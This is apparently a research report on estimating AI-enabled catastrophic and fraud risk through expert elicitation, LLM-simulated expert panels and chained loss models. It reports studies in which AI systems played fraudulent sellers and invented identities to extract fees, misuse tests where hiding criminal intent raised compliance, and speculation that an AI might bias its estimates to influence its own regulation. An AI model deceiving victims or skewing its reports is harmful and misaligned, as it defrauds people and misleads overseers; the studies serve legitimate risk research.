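Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour pilot of the procedure in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI system, given the hardest hacking exercise the system could solve. Professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%. For each of five exercises, the experts had seven and a half minutes to answer alone, five minutes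 to discuss and two and a half to revise. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question. The combined estimates were 30% to 35% for the AI systems of the time and 40% to 65% for a system that could solve the hardest exercises.

The experts worked in two groups with identical materials. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared the groups' answers and found an average difference of 16.6 percentage points, about as large as the uplift the experts were trying to estimate. Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, which they confirmed only by talking to the two after the workshop. These problems arose even though the question was narrow and the field has good records. The experts had a quarter of an hour per question, so the pilot probably doesn't show the procedure at its best, but few studies of AI risk can get much more of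 an expert's time.

### Weighting experts by their record

The pilot gave every expert the same weight. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke had proposed testing experts first and giving more weight to those who do well.

In Cooke's method, the analyst mixes the real questions with test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90% range, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The analyst then scores the answers to the test questions in two ways. The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the expert's medians and ranges match the true values. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true value below the range, nine between the bottom of the range and the median, nine between the median and the top, and one above the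 range. The score is the probability that such an expert would get results at least this far from the expected split by chance. If three true values fall below the range and three above, and the rest divide evenly around the median, the score is about 0.1. If five fall below the range and five above, it drops to about 0.0001.

The second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The weight is then the product of the two:

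Weight of an expert = statistical accuracy × information

An expert whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight. The analyst scales the remaining weights so that they add up to one and uses them to average the experts' distributions for the real questions.

Researchers have used Cooke's method for problems such as the effect of melting ice sheets on sea level, which 22 specialists estimated in a 2019 study. Weighting experts by performance doesn't always change the answer much. Lorenz and Fritz report that, in that study, performance weights and equal weights gave similar medians for the sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming.

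Good test questions are hard to find for unprecedented attacks. They have to resemble the real questions, because people who answer one kind of question well may not answer another kind well. Cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability records. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has no such database, since the rate of attempted sophisticated attacks in modern times is effectively zero. An analyst could ask about natural outbreaks or laboratory trials instead, but someone who predicts the course of an outbreak well may not be able to estimate how many extremists would like to cause one.

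Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either, as with the estimates of nuclear terrorism. If one expert puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 0.03%, ten years without an epidemic would do little to show whose estimate is better, because the first implies a 97% chance of that outcome and the second 99.7%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

Despite these problems, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths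 in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI systems could do.

The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities had effects of similar size. The superforecasters' medians were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

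The institute describes the 0.3% as a baseline, but it is an overall forecast for 2028, not an estimate of the risk without AI. It therefore includes the effect of whatever AI systems the respondents expected by then. They evidently didn't expect those systems to be very capable. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI has a certain capability can't consistently think AI is more than 20% likely to have it, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%.

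The median respondent thought that no AI system would match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI systems had probably also achieved another capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the survey then implies that forecasts for 2028 should have jumped to about 1.5%. A later survey gives a rough check. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question after August 2025. Their event was slightly broader, since it also covered outbreaks that cost at least a trillion dollars, but the median forecast was still 0.3%.

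This may be because the respondents did not know about o3's result, or because they expected AI companies to add safeguards. The mix of people was also different. But the original 1.5% may have overstated how much this capability matters. Someone asked in advance to imagine an AI system that beats top virologists by early 2026 would probably also imagine that AI had advanced much faster than expected in other ways. The test result may have seemed less alarming when it arrived without those other advances. So it is risky to treat the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5% as the effect of that one capability, or to insert a factor of five into a chain because an AI system has passed the test.

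The survey's finding on safeguards has similar limits. The experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading systems proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. This is good evidence that biosecurity experts think highly of the measures, but the respondents had to assume that governments and companies would put them into effect, and the survey didn't test how well they work.

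### Does the survey confirm Righetti's model?

The survey's results look much like those that Righetti got by multiplying six factors.

| | Williams and colleagues | Righetti's model for GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the epidemic | more than 100,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Who causes it | anyone | one to five people acting alone |
| Annual chance before the stated AI advances | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Annual chance after them | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists; 1.25% if half of non-experts can make a virus | 1.0% if AI crosses his laboratory and planning thresholds |

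The difference in death tolls matters little. Righetti's 90% range for deaths per epidemic starts at 100,000, so about 95% of the epidemics in his model would also count in the survey. The difference in causes matters more, because the survey's total includes states, organised groups and, at least in the later survey's definition, laboratory accidents, as well as lone attackers. If both baseline figures were right, lone attackers would account for about half of the risk from all human causes. That is possible but not obvious, and neither source argues for it.

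Even a closer match would be weak confirmation, because the two estimates share much of their evidence. Righetti is an author of both. He used the survey's answers to choose his figures for laboratory success and perseverance, and he compared one of his final results with the survey. The five superforecasters who reviewed his model had also answered the survey, and the institute had recommended them for the quality of their answers. If the survey's respondents shared a mistaken belief about how hard laboratory work is, it could have affected both estimates.

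As with Righetti's reviewers, the medians do not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200. An analyst who enters only the median into a chain discards this disagreement, which is probably what such a survey measures most reliably.

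### Checking the forecasters against a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues tested their 77 forecasters on one point. Before anyone had seen the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
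| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All the groups expected AI to help more than it did. Chance explains some of the gap, because only four people in the AI group succeeded. But the 95% confidence interval for four successes out of 77 has an upper limit of about 13%, so even the superforecasters' median was too high.

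The virologists did worst, even though they do this work for a living. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques are for a beginner, or may have pictured students with someone to ask for help. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups ranked in the same order in more than 75% of the samples. This is only weak evidence that superforecasters are better at such questions.

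Parry and colleagues also did something close to Cooke's weighting. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards accuracy and narrow ranges, and looked separately at the top-scoring fifth, made up of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median forecast for a large outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. But the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Skill at predicting a laboratory trial did little to reduce disagreement about the risk of an epidemic, presumably because so much of that risk depends on things the trial doesn't measure, such as how many people want to cause one.

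After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread of answers narrowed. But the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about the risk.

The two known errors go in opposite directions. Respondents in the first survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. An analyst therefore can't correct expert judgements about AI by scaling them all up or all down. The correction would have to depend on the kind of question, and there are two data points so far. Repeats of the laboratory trial could add more, because the forecasters also predicted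 that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for a single estimate of the risk of an epidemic, whereas SaferAI multiplies separate estimates. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, commented that he thought experts would do better without SaferAI's chain of estimates.

One of his reasons is that an expert who makes a direct estimate can use everything known about the system, whereas SaferAI's experts have only benchmark results to go on. Such an expert can also allow for things that the chain leaves out, such as the reactions of criminals and defenders, possible emergency action by governments if losses soar, and the good that AI does when defenders use it to find flaws first. Roger thinks that leaving out one such consideration can distort an estimate more than a poor figure for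 any single step. He would still like experts to explain their reasoning, with models of their own if they wish, and he welcomes better data on narrow questions as an input to their judgement.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Roger saw no advantage in such agreement. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, some of them must disagree with how the chain combines the steps. The analyst's choice of model has then hidden the disagreement without resolving it.

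SaferAI reasonably answered that two experts with different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that a narrow question makes it more likely that they have the same one in mind. It conceded that letting each expert imagine a different scenario might be useful, because the average would then cover more possibilities. It also accepted that better estimates of the steps may not produce a better total when multiplied together. Some of its experts had complained that the benchmark task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI would use direct estimates to find where its chains are unrealistic, but it has lacked the time and money to collect them.

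Righetti's review came close to such a comparison, because his reviewers could give a different total from the one the model calculated from their own figures. Several did, but their totals were generally similar to the model's, and GovAI's report treats the model as a good approximation to their views. This is a weak test, because people who have just seen a number tend to stay close to it. In a fair comparison, half of the experts would estimate the total before seeing any chain.

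The later survey allows another comparison with Righetti's model, this time using forecasters who, as far as is known, weren't working from it. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a new trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast for a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a little more than double. In Righetti's model, multiplying laboratory success by five for everyone without a biology doctorate has almost the same proportional effect, raising the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.33%. The model's risk only doubles because people with biology doctorates account for most of the initial risk and the uplift doesn't affect them. The forecasters may have reasoned in a similar way. So the two approaches can give similar estimates of how much a change affects the risk, even where nobody can verify the level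 of risk itself.

In biology, no outcome will show which of the two approaches was more accurate. An experiment would be more informative in a field with losses every year, such as fraud. Researchers could ask one group of fraud specialists to estimate next year's losses and another to estimate the factors, then score both when the year ends. Until someone does this, it seems best to collect both kinds of estimate and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the chain is missing something.

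### What specialists know and can share

Anterola and colleagues want panels that estimate biological risk to include people who can interpret biological tests, people who know the history of biological weapons, and people who work on defences. Some of these experts can't share what they know, because governments keep intelligence about past plots secret and explaining why a step is easy may help an attacker.

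Secrecy also interferes with the procedure, because the discussion stage of IDEA works only if experts can tell one another their reasons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters, 89 of them superforecasters, but it kept one question about biological risk out of the main event because the debate might have spread dangerous information. The forecasters answered questions about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. That avoids the hazard, but the forecasters lose the chance to correct one another's mistakes.

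Banks and payment companies can see which payments they block and which customers complain, so their fraud specialists may know success rates that outsiders can only guess. These companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep the details private, so an outside panel might get a well-informed number without the records behind it. New loss figures come out regularly, however, so an analyst can write test questions for these experts, which makes Cooke's method much better suited to fraud than to bioterrorism.

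Few people in either field also understand what current AI systems can do. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on thought that meaningful estimates need people with both kinds of knowledge, who are even rarer than domain experts. Jackson and colleagues expect this shortage to ease as more professionals use AI in their work. Some participants suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, while others doubted that generalists could judge a highly technical step. The laboratory trial is mildly encouraging on this point, but its forecasters predicted what novices would achieve, which may require less technical knowledge than judging the details of an attack.

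Cyber experts also have the advantage of a standard catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, so different panels can estimate probabilities for the same steps. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological and chemical weapons or for manipulation. Teams in those areas have to define their own steps, which makes it hard to reuse each other's estimates.

### Language models as substitute experts

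A language model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, whereas a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi procedure with language models. They prompted five copies of a model to play different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy summarised the experts' arguments without attributing them, and the five then revised their estimates.

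The correct values for attack steps are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on known benchmark scores. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, removed one AI system's score, and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 in the experts' roles, the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

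Most of this accuracy came from knowing which AI systems were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores was weak on one benchmark and negative on the other two. The panels were evidently good at ranking well-known AI systems and placing a missing one among them. That task is quite different from estimating how often a criminal group gets through a bank's checks, and even more different from estimating how many people want to start an epidemic.

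The panels' plausible ranges were also too narrow. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals, but a Monte Carlo simulation needs calibrated ranges. An analyst who used the panels' ranges unchanged would get a result that looked much more certain than it was.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts on questions without a known answer. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 percentage points of those from one of the two human groups, closer than the groups were to each other. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the panels matched the human medians well on probabilities but less well on the number of attackers and how often they would try. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated a larger increase from the more capable AI systems than the humans did, while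 GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to theirs. Both models' estimates for sea level in 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. The disagreement was greatest for open-ended counts and distant forecasts, where the humans were also least certain. Biological chains depend heavily on one such count, the number of people who would attempt an attack.

Five simulated experts are also much less informative than five people. In the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round, but only 0.5 points after discussion. The same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Agreement within a panel therefore mostly reflects the shared model. An analyst should use several models, because the gap between them is a better guide to uncertainty than the spread within one panel.

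One advantage of the method over human panels is that an analyst can question it again at almost no cost. Both ransomware panels put the average ransom payment surprisingly low. Their written reasoning showed that four of the five experts in each had multiplied the payment by the chance that a victim pays, although the question was only about victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, and most of the gap disappeared. They also gave GPT-5.1 more recent ice-sheet measurements, and its sea-level estimates fell by 11% to 28%. An analyst could use language models in this way to find ambiguous questions before paying human experts to answer them.

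Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were interested in simulated experts but divided about them. Some considered the approach too new and untested, and policymakers may trust it less than human judgement even where it is equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. If AI developers overrate or underrate what their systems can do, and the models have learned from what the developers publish, the estimates will repeat the error. A more capable system might also recognise that its answers could affect how people regulate it, and bias them for that reason.

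Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing estimates with the results of uplift trials, which can check one part of a chain even when nobody can check the whole. The same comparison would suit simulated experts in biology, where Lorenz and Fritz didn't test them. The simulated experts would have to give their forecasts before a trial's results came out, because a model trained on the results could repeat them.

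## How can AI's share of fraud losses be modelled?

People report thousands of frauds every day, so analysts have cases to count, unlike in bioterrorism, where there has been no known AI-assisted epidemic. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and $20.9 billion in losses. An analyst can't work out AI's share of that sum from complaints alone, because they rarely show which scammers used AI and can't show how much those scammers would have taken without it.

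A chained estimate is one way to approach the second question. SaferAI had experts estimate each factor in such a chain for ransomware, but none of the fraud studies described below does this, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

### A chain for scams

A simple chain for scams has five factors:

Annual loss = operators × contacts per operator × reply rate × payment rate × loss per victim

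Operators are the people who approach targets and keep the conversations going. According to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), online scam centres involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked and forced to work there. AI can replace some of these workers, so an analyst shouldn't estimate the first two factors separately. If a centre halves its staff and software doubles the number of contacts each remaining worker can handle, the loss stays the same.

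The reply rate is the share of contacts who answer, and the payment rate is the share of those people who then send money that reaches the scammer. Suppose AI doubles the number of contacts and raises the payment rate from 2% to 3% by making the conversations more convincing. Banks respond by stopping a third of the payments they would previously have let through.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | AI and tighter bank controls | AI, controls and a limited pool |
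|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Contacts per operator per year | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Reply rate | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Payment rate | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Victims per year | 4,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| Loss per victim, in dollars | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Annual loss, in dollars | 20 million | 60 million | 40 million | 32 million |

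The last column accounts for scammers running out of victims. Suppose only 10,000 people would ever fall for this scam, and each can lose their savings only once a year. Without AI, 4,000 of them pay and the other 60% escape. With AI, even after the banks' response, scammers put twice as much pressure on the same people. Each person now has to escape twice, which 60% × 60% = 36% of them manage, so the other 6,400 become victims.

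AI triples the losses in the simple product, but multiplies them by only 1.6 when both limits are applied. This lowers the marginal risk from $40 million to $12 million. The baseline still uses the old bank controls, because in this example the banks tightened them in response to AI. The total leaves out the downsides of the controls, such as delays to legitimate payments.

Scammers can run out of mule accounts as well as victims. They often move stolen money through these accounts, which belong to people they have recruited, sometimes without those people knowing what the accounts are for. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a defence that uses up these accounts. AI agents pose as victims, keep the scammer talking until they learn where to send the money, and report the account. In the simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once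 fake victims make up a large enough share of the people scammers talk to. Scammers can also get better at spotting fakes, but the defenders still win under the model's main assumptions. The result is about a model rather than real scammers, but it shows how a single defence can both lower the payment rate and drive operators out of business.

An analyst also has to decide whether a loss means the amount the scammer took or the amount the victim never got back. For some scams the two are similar because banks rarely refund victims. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation which found that in 2023 the three largest banks that own the payment network Zelle refunded customers who had been tricked into sending money only 12% of the time.

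### What the FBI counted

The 2025 report includes the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
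| Technical support scams | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. This helps explain why the average AI-related complaint involves about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Among investment frauds alone, the gap is much smaller, with an average of about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $119,000 for all complaints. The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete, as it covers only about 13,500 AI-related complaints, with $799 million in losses.

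A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to AI. The count could therefore include someone who put money into a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI, even if the scammers wrote every message themselves, and it would leave out someone who spent weeks chatting with a language model and took it for a person. It probably misses AI-generated text more often than AI-generated video, since a victim may notice that a caller's lips don't match the voice but has little reason to suspect a well-written email. If so, the 1% for business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to redirect payments, could be an especially large underestimate.

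The FBI itself thinks the count is too low. It compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This is probably true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

Investigators often can't determine much more than victims can about a fraudster's use of AI. The available incident reports rarely specify which AI system the criminals used, according to *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026).

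### How large is the total?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, collects its own reports. Satyam and colleagues give its figures as $15.9 billion for 2025 and $12 billion for 2024. The FBI's totals for the same years are $20.9 billion and $16.6 billion. They differ partly because the FTC's figure is for consumers, whereas the FBI's includes about $3 billion from business email compromise.

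That disagreement is small compared with the effect of under-reporting. The FTC estimated that the true cost to consumers in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, 16 times the reported amount. INTERPOL cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate of $442 billion in worldwide losses in 2025. If this figure and the FTC's upper figure were both right, the United States would account for roughly 44% of the world's losses with about 4% of its people. That seems unlikely, though the figures cover different years and probably different kinds of fraud. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes INTERPOL's warning that under-reporting makes the cost of fraud hard to estimate.

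Under-reporting doesn't affect AI's share of losses if people report AI-related scams as often as other scams. On that assumption, an analyst could apply the FBI's 4.3% to the FTC's upper figure and get about $8 billion. But nobody knows whether the assumption holds. Shame may make victims less likely to report a long romance scam than a fake invoice, and AI may be more common in one than in the other.

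### From AI-related losses to losses caused by AI

Even a perfect count of AI-aided scams wouldn't measure the harm that AI causes, because many of the scammers would have stolen some of the money anyway. Suppose AI-aided scams take an amount L in a year, and AI multiplied their takings by *u*. Without AI they would have taken L/*u*, so the part due to AI is:

AI's share = L − L/*u* = L(1 − 1/*u*)

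If *u* is 1, AI's share is zero, even if every scammer uses AI. If *u* is 2, AI's share is half of L. In the invented example, L is $32 million and *u* is 1.6, which gives the marginal risk of $12 million.

The next table applies the formula to the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025. The first row uses the FBI's count for L, and the other two assume that AI-aided scams are much more common than in that count.

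| Losses from AI-aided scams | *u* = 1.2 | *u* = 2 | *u* = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% of the total | $0.15 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.69 billion |
| 20% of the total | $0.70 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 50% of the total | $1.7 billion | $5.2 billion | $8.1 billion |

The largest value is more than 50 times the smallest, and the FBI's data don't rule out any of them. L is the more uncertain of the two inputs in this table, but better detection of AI could narrow its range. The range for *u* is harder to narrow because *u* depends on what scammers would have done without AI.

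When *u* differs between types of scam, the correct approach is to apply the formula to each type separately and add the results. Averaging *u* first can overstate AI's share. Suppose AI made no difference to half of L and quadrupled the takings behind the other half. AI's share is then 37.5% of L, but averaging the two multiples gives *u* = 2.5 and a share of 60%.

Finally, *u* has to describe scammers as a group. A scammer who uses AI might double his takings partly by reaching victims before a rival does, so total losses would rise by less than his gain. When scammers compete for the same victims, a multiple measured on individual scammers will tend to overstate AI's effect on total losses.

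### Where the figure of 4.5 comes from

The last column uses 4.5 because of a widely repeated claim that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. INTERPOL (2026) announced this figure in March without giving a source. It probably comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. According to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*, the company had made the same claim about cryptocurrency scams.

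According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis identified scammers who had bought AI tools with payments visible on a blockchain, the public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions. These operations took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others. Both figures are takings before subtracting what the scammers spent on staff, tools or laundering the money.

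The ratio *u* compares operations that bought AI tools with those that did not, so it also reflects other differences between them. A large scam centre has more money to spend on tools than a lone scammer, and it would take more from victims even without AI. If the operations that bought AI tools were already taking three times as much as the rest, a *u* of 4.5 would mean that AI had multiplied their takings by only 1.5. AI's share of those takings would then be 33%, not the 78% that the formula gives.

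The ratio could also understate how useful AI is to scammers. Some scammers in the comparison group may have used free AI tools or paid for them by card, which would raise that group's average. We can't tell from the ratio which error is larger. Even a correct value for cryptocurrency scams might not apply to fake invoices or phone calls.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that the operations linked to AI received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. The article's explanation is that AI lets the same operation reach more people and persuade more of them. But the number of transfers is the product of contacts, reply rate and payment rate, so it can't show which of these was higher. If both kinds of operation ran for equally long, the AI-linked ones received nine times as many transfers but about half as much money per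 transfer. In that case, assuming that AI raises every factor in fraud losses would give the wrong payment size, at least for this comparison.

Chainalysis's data could support a better estimate of *u*. Because blockchain records are dated, an analyst could compare a scam operation's revenue before and after it first bought an AI tool, then compare that change with the change at similar operations that bought none. This would remove the difference in size that existed between the two groups beforehand. It would still be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because scammers may buy tools just when they are expanding for other reasons.

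### Experiments on single steps

In February 2026, Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of how much AI systems help would-be fraudsters. They covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages: planning, gathering information on targets, creating false identities, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. They asked 14 AI systems two questions per stage, one after another. In one version of the questions they stated the criminal purpose, and in another they claimed a legitimate one, such as preparing a talk on security.

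Another AI system graded the 20,088 answers from 1 to 6. On immediate usefulness to a criminal, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning ready-to-use material. For the two systems whose safety training had been removed, 22.5% scored 4 or more. Hiding the criminal purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points. Mai and colleagues conclude that text-generating systems give relatively little help to fraudsters who don't make a serious effort to get around the safeguards.

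These scores, like those for biological attack plans, aren't probabilities that an analyst can put into the chain. The average score may also understate AI's usefulness to a persistent criminal, who can rephrase a question or choose a more compliant system, and who needs only one good script for thousands of contacts. Nobody measured what people could find by searching the web, so the graders relied on experts' expectations to judge whether an answer went beyond that. The test also covered only text, although Mai and colleagues note that much of the reported AI fraud involves images and video.

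It also measured AI as an adviser. In the invented example, AI increased losses by doing the scammers' work for them. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested this for a small scam in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten AI systems played the seller in 1,200 conversations, with no attempt to get around their safeguards. In each conversation, the same system also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from credulous to guarded.

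The buyer paid in 737 conversations, or 61%. The buyers were simulated and had been told that they wanted the furniture and would pay a delivery fee, so this figure does not estimate how often real buyers would pay. The most guarded character, who wanted proof of the seller's identity, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the AI system agreed to play the seller. Some sellers got past this character by inventing a name or a phone number.

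The cost is more informative. All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, so a $70 fee would cover the cost of the AI even if only one conversation in about 4,700 led to a payment. Real conversations may run longer, and the scammer also needs marketplace accounts and somewhere to receive the money. But the cost of labour, which used to limit small scams, would hardly matter any more. Small scams would instead be limited by the accounts, the banks and the number of people willing to pay.

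The ten systems also behaved very differently. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations, while Kimi got the money in 99 of 120. A scammer can pick the system that complies most often, so the worst system's result matters more to a risk model than the average.

To estimate the payment rate, an analyst needs trials with human targets. Mai and colleagues cite a phishing trial by Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen, in which emails written by AI systems deceived 11% of older volunteers. An analyst could use that figure in the "with AI" column of a chain, but measuring the uplift would also require sending similar volunteers emails written by people. To imitate a romance scam, which takes longer, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to chat for several weeks with either a person or an AI system, then count how many agree to a harmless request at the end. The result would probably still overestimate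 the payment rate, since agreeing to a small favour is much easier than sending a stranger one's savings. The ratio between the two groups' rates might carry over to real scams better than either rate alone.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 types of AI risk, including fraud, was to cause various levels of harm by late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society.

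The experts did not place fraud among the five most severe risks, but they gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, even in a scenario where governments and companies take practical measures against them. Only five risks were above 10% in that scenario, and fraud was not one of them, so the experts' average for fraud was between 5% and 10%. They also judged finance to be one of the three most vulnerable sectors across most of the risks.

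This is hard to reconcile with the global loss figures. If fraud costs $442 billion a year, AI would need to cause only about 4.5% of it for the total to pass $100 billion in five years. Experts who thought that unlikely may have expected AI's share to be smaller, pictured a single disaster instead of many small thefts, or considered harm other than financial loss. Saeri and colleagues caution that respondents could have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

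The category below catastrophic, "severe", covers financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion. AI-related fraud in the United States alone may already fall in this range, since the FBI's count of $893 million and a *u* of only 1.2 would put AI's share at about $150 million a year. The survey is therefore most useful for comparing fraud with other AI risks, and it has no estimate of any single factor in the chain.

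### Why a trend is not a chained estimate

Consultancies and payment companies also publish forecasts of fraud losses. Satyam and colleagues cite a projection that scams in which victims authorise the payment themselves will cost $7.6 billion by 2028 across six major markets, based on growth of 12% a year. Unlike a chained estimate, a forecast like this extends a total into the future without a separate term for AI, so it can't be used to work out how much of the growth AI causes or what would happen if banks stopped more payments.

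Forecasts that extend a recent growth trend can be badly wrong. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of about $40 billion for 2025, nearly twice the actual figure.

Growth then slowed to about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, even though generative AI became widely available in those years, after ChatGPT's release. AI may still have added to losses, which might have grown even more slowly without it. The earlier surge also coincided with the pandemic and a boom in cryptocurrency. But anyone who attributes the recent growth to AI has to explain why losses grew faster before scammers had these tools.

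## Can a chain estimate the risk of an AI-driven bank run?

In a bank run, so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. Even a sound bank is vulnerable to one, because it lends out most of its deposits for long periods but lets customers withdraw them at any time. A false rumour could therefore make a bank fail if enough people acted on it.

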